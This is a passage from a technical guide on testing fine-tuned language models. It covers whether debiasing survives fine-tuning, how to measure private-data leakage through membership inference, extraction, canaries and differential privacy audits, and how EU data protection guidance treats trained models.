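The result suggests that our company could instead fine-tune first and add the debiasing weights afterwards. The company would need weights made for the same base model and would have to measure its own error gaps again. Arzaghi and colleagues found that fairness improved less when the language model itself did the classification than when a separate classifier used its embeddings. They suspect that one cause is the constraint that keeps the treated model close to the original, and BiasUnlearn has a similar constraint.

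### Fine-tuning on debiased text

Some teams try to reduce a model's bias by cleaning the text they fine-tune it on. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues filtered strong stereotypes out of a text collection that mentioned men more than twice as often as women. They then added female versions of sentences about men, using a language model to reject swaps that were ungrammatical or implausible. A human checker judged 77 per cent of the resulting decisions correct, compared with 40 per cent for simple word swapping.

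They used LoRA to fine-tune three models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on the debiased text. They also fine-tuned each model on similar text that had not been debiased, a comparison missing from many earlier studies. The table below gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its last two columns show how far, and in which direction, the model's completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." departed from an even balance of men and women.

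| Version | CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) | BBQ gender bias (0 is neutral) | Typically female occupations | Typically male occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 64.1 | 0.112 | 0.21, female | 0.29, male |
| Fine-tuned on the original text | 60.3 | 0.016 | 0.10, female | 0.30, male |
| Fine-tuned on the debiased text | 62.5 | 0.077 | 0.24, female | 0.03, male |

Fine-tuning on the debiased text improved the scores on both benchmarks, but fine-tuning on the original text improved them more. The gain between the first and last rows could therefore come from fine-tuning itself. Results for the smaller models were also inconsistent.

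In the occupation test, debiasing almost eliminated the tendency to complete sentences about typically male occupations with men, but it made the association of typically female occupations with women stronger than ordinary fine-tuning did. This effect did not appear in the standard benchmark results. It is consistent with the treatment, which added women to sentences about men but not men to sentences about women. Each version appears to come from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Fine-tuning on either text also reduced the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on a general language test, from 60 per cent to about 54 or 55.

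Görge and colleagues think a small dataset may be too weak to undo associations learned from a much larger one, especially if it omits stereotypes without contradicting them. This explanation fits the linear model of image classifiers.

### Storing the debiasing in separate weights

If a model can forget its debiasing during fine-tuning, a natural remedy is to store the debiasing in weights that fine-tuning can't change. Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, tried this with BERT. They froze the model and trained a small set of parameters on counterfactually augmented text. For the task itself they did the reverse, freezing the debiasing parameters and training the rest of the model. On the biographies, they tried four ways of storing the debiasing:

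| Where the debiasing is stored | CrowS-Pairs score before task training | True-positive-rate gap after it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 57.25 | 13.05 |
| Vectors added to the input (prompt tuning) | 51.91 | 11.98 |
| A sparse selection of weights | 55.34 | 12.04 |
| Small layers inserted into the network | 53.82 | 13.22 |
| LoRA | 54.20 | 13.67 |

Accuracy was about 81 per cent in every case. Two of the methods reduced the gap by about a point, and the other two left it slightly larger than ordinary fine-tuning did. Jin and colleagues saw gaps on this task vary by about 0.6 points between runs, so even the better results are modest. The paper reports that lower intrinsic bias went with lower downstream bias, but the table gives little support for this. The sparse weights improved the CrowS-Pairs score least, yet produced almost the smallest gap.

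Even if the debiasing weights are frozen, their effect can change during fine-tuning because the rest of the network still changes. The frozen weights receive different inputs, and later layers can use their output differently. When Agarwal and colleagues reused the debiasing weights on another hate-speech dataset, the results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, also from 2023, tested similar methods on BERT and on GPT-2, an early generative model. Small inserted layers worked best for gender, lowering GPT-2's average CrowS-Pairs score from 56.87 to 52.29 over five runs while training less than 0.3 per cent as many weights as the model contains. They worked less well for race and religion. In BERT, every variant of counterfactual training raised the religion score on CrowS-Pairs, in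 one case from 62.86 to 83.05. The researchers suspect the cause was the word lists, which were shorter and more ambiguous than those for gender. They also fine-tuned models on WinoBias but did not compare treated and untreated models under the same fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether the debiasing lasted.

### Training for the worst-served group

Distributionally robust optimisation changes what fine-tuning tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which can hide a high loss in a small group. The robust version minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

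minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of *L*(θ, *g*)

Suppose 90 per cent of the examples have a loss of 0.2 and the rest, all from one group, have a loss of 1.0. The average loss is 0.28, but the robust objective is 1.0, and training can reduce it only by lowering the small group's loss.

RobustDebias, by Gandhi and colleagues, adapts this idea to cases where nobody has defined the groups in advance. A second network sorts the sentences into hidden groups, giving more weight to kinds of bias that are rare in the data, and training then concentrates on the sentences with the highest losses in each group. The model was trained on template sentences that mention people of various groups, and it had to guess the hidden word for the person. After training on about 157,000 such sentences, BERT had a StereoSet score of 52.25, compared with 59.15 after ordinary training on the same data. For RoBERTa,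 the scores were 54.91 and 65.13.

This comparison separates the training objective from the data, which many debiasing studies do not do. But BERT and RoBERTa are not generative models, and all the scores are intrinsic. Gandhi and colleagues trained the models to guess words in templates and did not test a task such as sorting biographies. Their labels also distinguish kinds of bias, such as gender and religion, but not men from women, so nothing in the objective directly requires the models to treat men and women equally. It is also unclear how reliable the differences are, because the main text describes one training run per method and the appendix describes an average over five.

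Our company could apply the robust objective to men and women within each occupation, but this has the same drawbacks as reweighting. It needs gender labels, and the "worst group" might consist of a couple of unusual biographies.

### A paired test for returning bias

Since none of these methods guarantees a fairer final model, the company has to test its own. The following procedure separates the effect of the starting model from the effect of fine-tuning:

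1. Run the same intrinsic test on the original and the debiased model.
2. Fine-tune both on the same data with the same settings. Repeat this with, for example, five random seeds.
3. Measure the downstream gap of all ten fine-tuned models on the same held-out people.
4. Repeat the intrinsic test from step 1 on all ten.

The original model is the control. Without it, the company could mistake a change that fine-tuning would have caused anyway for an effect of the debiasing, an error that Görge and colleagues describe.

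A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and results can vary widely between seeds. In the 2023 comparison, BERT's race score on CrowS-Pairs after one treatment had a standard deviation of 4.16 points over five runs. Yahia and colleagues examined ten models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 points, but their physical appearance scores spanned 19.44. The company should therefore report each kind of bias separately. It should include groups that the treatment did not target, because Chand and colleagues found that reducing one bias can increase another.

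When the models are generative, both should receive the same prompt, with any answer options in random order. A refusal or an unusable answer should count as an error, because dropping it could hide a difference between groups. For instance, if a model refuses more often when the biography describes a woman, a gap calculated only from its valid answers would not include that difference.

Step 4 is straightforward for a model that still answers in words. A model with a classification head no longer gives probabilities for words, so the company would have to reattach the original output layer to the fine-tuned encoder. The company should then also check the model's language ability.

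### Why an intrinsic score cannot be subtracted from a gap

A CrowS-Pairs score is a percentage of sentence pairs, while a true-positive-rate gap is the difference between the percentages of men and women whom the classifier recognises, so a change in one can't be added to the other. If debiasing lowers a model's CrowS-Pairs score from 60 to 52, and the fine-tuned model has a true-positive-rate gap of 8 points, it doesn't follow that the gap would have been 16 points without debiasing.

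No general figure exists for how much the gap changes with each point of intrinsic bias, so a change in one cannot be converted into a change in the other. In the study by Arzaghi and colleagues, the same treatment slightly reduced Llama's disparity on the income task but raised it on the credit task.

The company can subtract one score from another only when both measure the same thing in the same way. It can compare the debiased model's CrowS-Pairs scores before and after fine-tuning, or the downstream gaps of the two fine-tuned models. It can also subtract the before and after scores for selection bias in *Bias after Prompting*, because both tests use the same formula.

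### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company tests both fine-tuned models on the same 100 male and 100 female surgeons. With the first seed, the results are:

| Starting model | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 72 | 14 |
| Debiased | 84 | 76 | 8 |

The debiased start seems to have reduced the gap by 6 points, but another sample of surgeons would give different figures. For true-positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of a gap is

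√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With both rates near 0.8 and 100 people per group, the standard error of each gap is √(0.0016 + 0.0016), or about 5.7 points. A 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 3 to 25 points for the original model and from −3 to 19 for the debiased one. The company has to test the difference between the two gaps, because the fact that only the second interval includes zero does not prove that the debiased model is fairer.

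If each model had been tested on different people, the standard error of that difference would be about 8 points. Testing both on the same people reduces it, because only those whom the models classify differently contribute to the difference. Suppose 8 of the women are recognised only by the model with the debiased start and 4 only by the other. For the men, the numbers are 3 and 5. In a group of *n* people, with *b* recognised only by one model and *c* only by the other, the variance of the difference in rates is

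( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*²

Adding the variances for women and men and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 4.4 points. The interval for the 6-point reduction runs from about −3 to 15, so the company cannot tell whether the debiased start helped. With 400 people per group and the same proportions, it would run from about 1.6 to 10.4, which would be good evidence of a benefit.

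Running more seeds does not reduce the error that comes from testing on a limited number of people. Suppose the reductions over five seeds are 6, 9, 2, 8 and 5 points. Their average is 6, and an interval based only on the variation between seeds runs from 2.6 to 9.4. This interval leaves out the error from the choice of surgeons, because all five results depend on the same 200. To account for both sources of error, the company can randomly resample the people and the seeds many times, recalculate the reduction each time, and base the interval on the spread of the results.

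Our company won't have 100 female surgeons in a dataset of 3,000 biographies. It could use labelled test examples from *Bias in Bios*, if the developers of the debiased model did not train on them, or average the gaps over several occupations. Chance differences in either direction increase an average of absolute gaps, so even a perfectly fair model would have an average of about 4.5 points if the standard error for each occupation were 5.7 points.

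### Reading the results

Before looking at the results, the company should decide the largest difference it would ignore. The invented results below assume a limit of 3 points. The original model's intrinsic score is 60 before and after fine-tuning, where 50 is neutral.

| Conclusion | Debiased model's intrinsic score, before and after | Gap with original start | Gap with debiased start | Reduction, with 95% interval |
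|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 52, 52 | 13 | 5 | 8 (5 to 11) |
| Returned | 52, 60 | 13 | 13 | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| Newly learned from the task data | 52, 52 | 13 | 13 | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| Cannot tell | 52, 55 | 14 | 8 | 6 (−3 to 15) |

Debiasing counts as "kept" only if the intrinsic score stays stable and there is a clear benefit downstream. If the original model also ends up with no gap, the test cannot show that debiasing helped on this task.

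The bias has returned if the debiased model's intrinsic score has risen to the original's level and the model no longer has an advantage downstream. The model may have forgotten its debiasing or relearned the bias from the biographies. To find out which, the company could fine-tune another copy of the debiased model on texts that do not mention people, such as product descriptions. If that copy's intrinsic score also rises, forgetting is the more likely explanation.

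In the "newly learned" row, the intrinsic test still shows the effect of debiasing, but both models have the same downstream gap. The gap probably came from the task data, though the pretrained model might also contain a bias that the intrinsic test missed. The company can check by deleting gendered wording from the biographies and fine-tuning both models again. If the gap shrinks for both, the wording was at least partly responsible, and a more thoroughly debiased starting model would probably not have prevented it.

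Most small tests will end in "cannot tell", because showing that two models are practically equal takes more data than many teams expect. At the rate of disagreement in the surgeon example, an interval of −3 to 3 points would require about 850 men and 850 women. A company with fewer people in its test should report the interval it obtained, and should not treat failure to detect a difference as evidence that the bias has not returned.

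## Measuring how much private data a model leaks

The company needs several tests for leakage because each covers a different kind of leak. Some try to determine whether a record was in the training data, and others try to make the model reproduce it. A third kind checks what the model does with personal information that people enter while using it.

### Guessing who was in the training data

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data (a member) or a new one from the same source (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and has to guess whether the record is a member. For our company, a correct guess could reveal to an employer that one of its surgeons was looking for another job.

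The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record:

loss = −ln *p*(correct label)

Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss on a record suggests that the record was in that data. If the model gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.95 for one surgeon's biography and 0.70 for another's, the losses are 0.05 and 0.36. An attacker with a threshold of 0.1 would infer that only the first biography was in the training data. The attack needs only the record, its label and the model's confidence in that label.

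The attack's weakness is that some records have a low loss whether or not the model has seen them. Any competent model will have a low loss on a biography that mentions a nursing degree and ten years on a hospital ward. When Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on an image classifier, it guessed correctly 60 per cent of the time. It was always right that the 1 per cent of images with the highest losses were not in the training data. But on the 1 per cent with the lowest losses, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, so it could not confidently identify any image that was in the training data.

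### Comparing with reference models

A stronger attack asks how the model would have treated this particular record if it had never seen it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates this with reference models, also known as shadow models. The attacker trains many models in the same way as the target, half of them with the record and half without. For each one, the attacker converts the probability *p* of the correct label into a score that roughly follows a bell curve:

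φ = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it. The likelihood ratio is the density of the target model's score under the first distribution divided by its density under the second.

Suppose a surgeon has an unusual biography. Models trained without it typically give "surgeon" a probability of 0.30 (φ = −0.85), and models trained with it give 0.90 (φ = 2.20). The company's model gives 0.85 (φ = 1.73). If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, this score is about 25 times as likely for a model that saw the biography as for one that didn't. For a typical nurse, the probability is 0.98 without the record and 0.99 with it. If the company's model gives 0.99, the ratio is only about 1.3, which is almost no evidence that the model saw the record. The loss attack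 would have ranked the nurse as more likely than the surgeon to be in the training data, because the nurse has the lower loss.

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that LiRA typically requires training dozens of reference models, which is prohibitive for large models, and calls this retraining the main obstacle to routine audits. RMIA, a later attack, compares the record with many others from the same population and can work with one or two reference models.

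Computing time is less of a problem for our company, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Judging by the training times of Steed and colleagues, 256 reference models would take roughly half a day on one graphics processor, if the time scales with the amount of data. The company could use them to measure leakage only from its own biographies. A similar test of the pretraining data would require pretraining the model many times.

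### Why fifty identified people matter

An attack produces a score for each record, and the attacker chooses a threshold above which to declare it a member. Here the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Researchers summarise the two rates in several ways:

- AUC is here the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.
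- Attacker advantage is TPR − FPR at a chosen threshold. Guessing gives zero. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, report it at a fixed false-positive rate.
- TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1 per cent, is the share of members that the attack finds while making hardly any false accusations.

Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At a strict threshold, the attack catches 50 members and raises 1 false alarm. The TPR is 5 per cent and the FPR 0.1 per cent, so the advantage is only 4.9 percentage points. If the attack can't tell the remaining people apart at all, its AUC is

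0.001 × 0.05/2 + 0.999 × (0.05 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.52

Judged by its AUC, the attack is barely better than guessing. Yet 50 of the 51 people it flagged were in the training data, and random guessing at the same false-positive rate would have caught about one. The AUC is low because it averages over all thresholds, including many at which an attacker would wrongly flag hundreds of people. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. In their experiment, the simple loss attack had an accuracy of 60 per cent but a true-positive rate of zero at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

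How much a flagged name proves also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If π is that share, the precision (the share of flagged people who are members) is

precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

| Members among the candidates | Precision with TPR 5% and FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |

The first row is closer to the case of a recruiter who already suspects a few colleagues of applying, and the last row is closer to that of an outsider who has collected every surgeon's biography on the web.

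In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and several co-authors (2026) argue that earlier tests made LiRA look too strong, partly by assuming equal numbers of members and non-members. They also object to setting the threshold with the target's own membership labels, which an outsider does not have. On CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained to avoid overfitting, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1 per cent fell from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent, and to 0.5 per cent when the classifiers also started from a pretrained model. When thresholds came from reference models and members made up 10 per cent of candidates, average precision was 91 per cent without the pretrained start and 71 per cent with it. The people an attack flags at very strict thresholds also change from one run to the next.

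These results weaken the case that an outsider could prove any one person's membership. They are less reassuring to a company auditing its own model, because the company knows who the members are and can set the threshold exactly. Jebreel and Sánchez say that moderate precision does not remove the risk, since someone could still investigate a flagged name further.

They also offer a simple first check, which is to divide the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records. The ratio was 71 for the overfitted CIFAR-10 models and 1.9 for the better-trained ones, although both classified about 94 per cent of new images correctly. A high ratio would be a clear warning for our company. A ratio near 1 would not show that the model is safe, because the ratio is an average and a few people's data could still be exposed.

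### How a membership test can mislead

Many tests of language models have compared members with poorly chosen non-members. Researchers often don't know exactly what a model trained on, so they take texts from before its data cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reviews this practice and the 2024 critiques of it by Duan, Das, Maini, Meeus and their co-authors. Researchers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for some attacks. But newer texts differ from older ones in topic and wording, so an attack can separate the two groups without detecting any trace of training. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

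Our company could make the same mistake by using last year's applicants as members and this year's as non-members. It should instead set aside a random part of its biographies before fine-tuning and use those as non-members. It can also check the split by computing the attack's score with a model that wasn't trained on any of the biographies. The AUC should then be about 0.5, and a higher value means the two groups differ in some way other than membership.

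Hayes and colleagues tested whether the attacks had failed because they were weak or because language models leak little. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and ran LiRA with 128 of them per attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that saw each text once and had a typical amount of data for their size. Repetition raised a small model's AUC from 0.620 after one pass over its dataset to 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, so low scores from pretraining are weak evidence that our company's biographies won't leak.

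A weak attack can also make a leaky model look safe. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the older attack found 17.5 per cent of the members and the new one found 66.3 per cent. The new attack uses the untuned model as its only reference and focuses on the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. It needs no training and only one pass through each model per text, so a team with a generative model has little reason to use the loss attack instead.

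Even for a strong attack, the TPR at a low FPR is an average over people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a contrived "name and shame" program that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, but the leak adds only 0.1 percentage points to the TPR in a test on 1,000 members, and less in a test with more members.

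Aerni and colleagues recommend testing the records most likely to leak. They plant artificial records, known as canaries, that resemble the most vulnerable real ones, and measure the attack's success on the canaries alone. They also adapt the attack to the model's defence. When they re-examined five published defences with these methods, they found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had. For our company, a suitable canary might be an invented surgeon's biography labelled "rapper", because a model can hardly get that label right unless it has memorised the record.

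### Exposure of planted strings

A team with a generative model can also measure how strongly the model remembers a planted secret. Before fine-tuning, it inserts a sentence such as "The applicant's reference number is 482913", with six digits chosen at random. Afterwards it asks how probable the model finds that sentence compared with the same sentence containing every other six-digit number. If the true number has rank *r* among *N* candidates, with 1 the most probable, its exposure is

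exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

With a million candidates, the maximum exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The planted number has this exposure if it ranks first. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try when following the model's order.

If the model had not memorized the number, the number's rank would be random. The chance of an exposure of at least *k* bits would then be about 1 in 2^*k*, so an exposure of at least 1 bit would occur by luck about half the time, and one of at least 10 bits about once in a thousand tries. The team should plant several strings, since a single low score may also be luck.

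The test requires control of the training data, access to the model's probabilities, and a random secret. A model may rank "London" highly as someone's home town without having memorised anything, but a random number such as 482913 is unlikely to rank highly unless the model has memorised it. If the secret ranks first, an attacker who can score all the candidates would find it, but the model will not necessarily print it when asked. The number of times the team inserts the secret should match the repetition in the real data, because a test with fifty copies is weak evidence about an applicant whose details appear once.

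### Getting the model to reproduce a detail

Extraction tests measure the extraction rate, which is the share of targeted details that the model reproduces. In a true-prefix test, the tester gives the model the exact text that came before a personal detail in the training data and checks whether it continues with that detail. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested for people's names using prefixes of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). They also ran an enhanced version in which the prefix included the first letter of the name.

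The test assumes a well-informed attacker, for instance someone who has a redacted copy of the records and wants to fill in the gaps. Asking the model about a person is easier but can miss details that the right prefix would reveal. Szep and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts and concluded that the true-prefix rate is roughly a lower bound on what an attacker could extract.

The result depends on how the model selects each token. With greedy decoding, it takes the most probable next token, so the test gives the same answer each time. With sampling, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so repeated attempts can give different answers. Szep and colleagues drew 32 samples per prefix. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 5 per cent and another name 30 per cent. Greedy decoding will never produce the right name, but 32 samples will include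 it with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. An attacker still has to work out which of the sampled names is correct.

Repeated sampling also rewards guessing. If a surname is common enough for any model to give it a 2 per cent chance, 32 samples will contain it 48 per cent of the time, with no memory of the person at all. The tester therefore needs to run the same prefixes through the untuned model. Szep and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned on a German hospital's private discharge summaries, which the untuned models can hardly have seen. These are the numbers of correct names in the enhanced test with greedy decoding:

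| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 |

Gemma and the 8-billion-weight Llama both recovered fewer names after fine-tuning than before, although the last column alone suggests that Gemma leaks much more than Llama. Only the smallest model recovered more, and even that increase needs care because its 91 correct answers covered just 15 different names, the same number as before.

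The baseline matters even more for a looser count, which accepts any name from the dataset, even another patient's. For the smallest Llama, this count was 11,754 after fine-tuning, compared with 9,638 for the untuned model.

A fine-tuned model can recover fewer names in total and still have memorised some, because it may have lost more lucky guesses than it gained memorised names. Our company should compare the models name by name and examine the names that only the fine-tuned one recovers. It should also test prefixes from biographies held out of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches a model the general style of the documents, which can improve its guesses about everyone, and the held-out biographies show by how much.

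Extraction and membership tests cannot replace each other. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as part of their models' training data and how easily it could be extracted. A membership test may show that a model was trained on a biography even when the biography cannot be extracted.

### Differential privacy

All of these tests show only what a particular attack found. Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, state the standard definition. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *X* and *X*′ be two datasets that differ in at most one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E*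 of possible trained models,

Pr[ *M*(*X*) ∈ *E* ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ *M*(*X*′) ∈ *E* ] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes which model training produces. δ is a small allowance for failure, often around 0.00001. Developers usually get the guarantee by limiting each record's influence on training and adding random noise.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *X* contain a certain surgeon's biography and *X*′ lack it, and let *E* be all the models for which an attack declares the surgeon a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

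TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, and leaving out the tiny δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

With ε = 2, no attack on the surgeon can succeed more than 0.74 per cent of the time at that false-positive rate. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298 per cent, which rules out nothing because it is above 100 per cent. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the evidence for that has to come from tests, not from the guarantee.

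The differential privacy guarantee covers one record in one training run. If an applicant submitted two biographies, the limit on leakage from both together is looser. Fine-tuning with differential privacy also doesn't protect the text used in pretraining. Abascal and colleagues point out that someone whose record is in both datasets may not get the promised protection even for the fine-tuning data, because the starting model already depends on that record.

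### Checking epsilon with an attack

An auditor can use the same inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves certain rates, ε must be at least large enough to permit them:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

As Aerni and colleagues explain, these rates describe a single record over many runs of the training procedure, rather than an average over a population, and auditors choose the record most likely to leak. Suppose an auditor invents an unusual biography, fine-tunes 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without it, and attacks them all. If the attack detects the biography in 50 of the models trained on it and raises 1 false alarm on the others, the estimate is ln(0.05/0.001), or about 3.9.

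That figure depends heavily on the one false alarm. Two would have given 3.2, and none would have given infinity. A sound audit therefore uses confidence intervals. The 95 per cent interval for the TPR starts at 3.7 per cent, and the interval for the FPR goes up to 0.56 per cent. Putting these two pessimistic values into the formula gives

ln(0.037/0.0056) ≈ 1.9

The auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least 1.9. With no false alarms, this lower bound would be 2.3. Even an attack that got all 2,000 models right would establish only that ε is at least 5.6, so an audit of this size cannot confirm a leak as large as ε = 8.

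If the developer had promised ε = 1, a result of 1.9 would be strong evidence of an error in the code or the privacy calculation. The same result is consistent with a promise of ε = 8, but it does not show that the true value is 1.9. A lower bound near zero is the least informative result because it may reflect strong privacy, a poor attack or too few models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that reasonable estimates at low false-positive rates would often require training an impractical number of models.

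### Personal information in use

Membership and extraction tests detect only traces of training data, not leaks of information that someone gives the model while using it. If a recruiter gives an assistant access to an applicant's file and asks it to write to the applicant's current employer, the assistant should not mention the applicant's desired salary. Contextual privacy covers judgements like this, where a detail may be appropriate to share with one person but not with another.

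*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde et al., 2026) measures leakage with two benchmarks. PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email. The model receives a record of what the assistant has done so far, along with details about the user, and has to choose the appropriate option. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which it chooses correctly. CIMemories tests assistants that remember earlier conversations. A response fails if it brings up something from a previous session that does not belong in the new one. Another language model judges the responses, and the score is the percentage that pass.

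Higher scores are better on both, unlike in the leakage tests. Goel and colleagues report the relative change after fine-tuning:

change = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

A fall in accuracy from 90 to 72 per cent is a relative drop of 20 per cent but only 18 percentage points, so readers also need the original accuracy. The company should run the same scenarios before and after fine-tuning, since Goel and colleagues found that general safety and ability tests can miss a large decline. It should also check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts by hand. These benchmarks hardly apply if the company's model only outputs an occupation, but they matter if it writes messages or handles files.

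### When a model counts as personal data

European law attaches consequences to these measurements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a company that wants to share its model may need to know which of the two the model contains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the member states, set out the test in December 2024. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the data:

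- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it, on purpose or by accident, through queries

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and technology available. They decide case by case, and the opinion sets no numerical limit for any attack. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can reach. A model built to provide personal data about the people whose data it was trained on can't be anonymous.

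The opinion lists membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction among the attacks to test for. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. The developer also has to document who tested the model, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the anonymisation worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Because the standard refers to every person, an AUC near 0.5 would be a poor defence if the same attack could confidently identify 50 applicants.

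The opinion still stood in 2026, when EDPB and EDPS (2026) relied on it in their joint response to proposed changes in EU digital law (the EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions). Under the opinion, authorities should consult the latest guidance on anonymisation, which in 2024 was an opinion from 2014. In July 2026 the board adopted a draft replacement for that guidance, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cites Opinion 28/2024 and also applies to AI models. Iceland's Data Protection Authority, in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*, says the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026.

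Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or draw a specific and meaningful inference about the person. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis but are not automatically personal. To judge an inference, the draft suggests comparing data that include the person's record with data that leave it out, a test that closely resembles LiRA and differential privacy. If the company's model can infer something about a surgeon only when her biography was in the training set, the inference relies on her data. If a model fine-tuned without her biography can infer it equally well, the inference comes from a general pattern.

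The draft also says that an attack can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. In one example, someone infers employees' salaries and gets one right but cannot tell which, so the attack does not count as a success. Precision is therefore legally relevant, as well as the number of members an attack finds.

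The answer can also depend on who holds the model. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft follows a ruling of the EU Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the definition of personal data along those lines, but Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS were uneasy about the wording. Our company would still have duties over the original biographies, which are personal data whatever the tests show about the model.

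## What private data can remain after fine-tuning

The people in the fine-tuning data, who in our case are the company's own applicants, are usually the most exposed because the model trains on their records several times. People in the pretraining text face a smaller risk, but fine-tuning does not remove it and can sometimes increase it.

### How exposure falls as the dataset grows

Tobaben and colleagues measured how the risk to fine-tuning records changes with the number of examples in each category. They fine-tuned image classifiers on datasets of many sizes, mostly by training a new last layer on a frozen encoder, and attacked them with LiRA. The attacker's advantage followed a power law:

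log(TPR − FPR) = −β log *S* + constant

Here *S* is the number of examples per category. At the higher false-positive rates in the study, β was about 0.5, so quadrupling the number of examples per category halves the advantage.

A simplified classifier explains the 0.5. It averages the training examples in each category and scores a new example by how well it matches that average. One record makes up 1/*S* of the average, so including it shifts its own score by an amount proportional to 1/*S*. The attacker has to distinguish this shift from random variation due to the category's other records, and that variation shrinks only as 1/√*S*. If the shift is a tenth of the variation with 100 examples, it is a twentieth with 400. The shift is also larger for a record far from its category's average, so an unusual surgeon's biography is easier to detect than a typical one.

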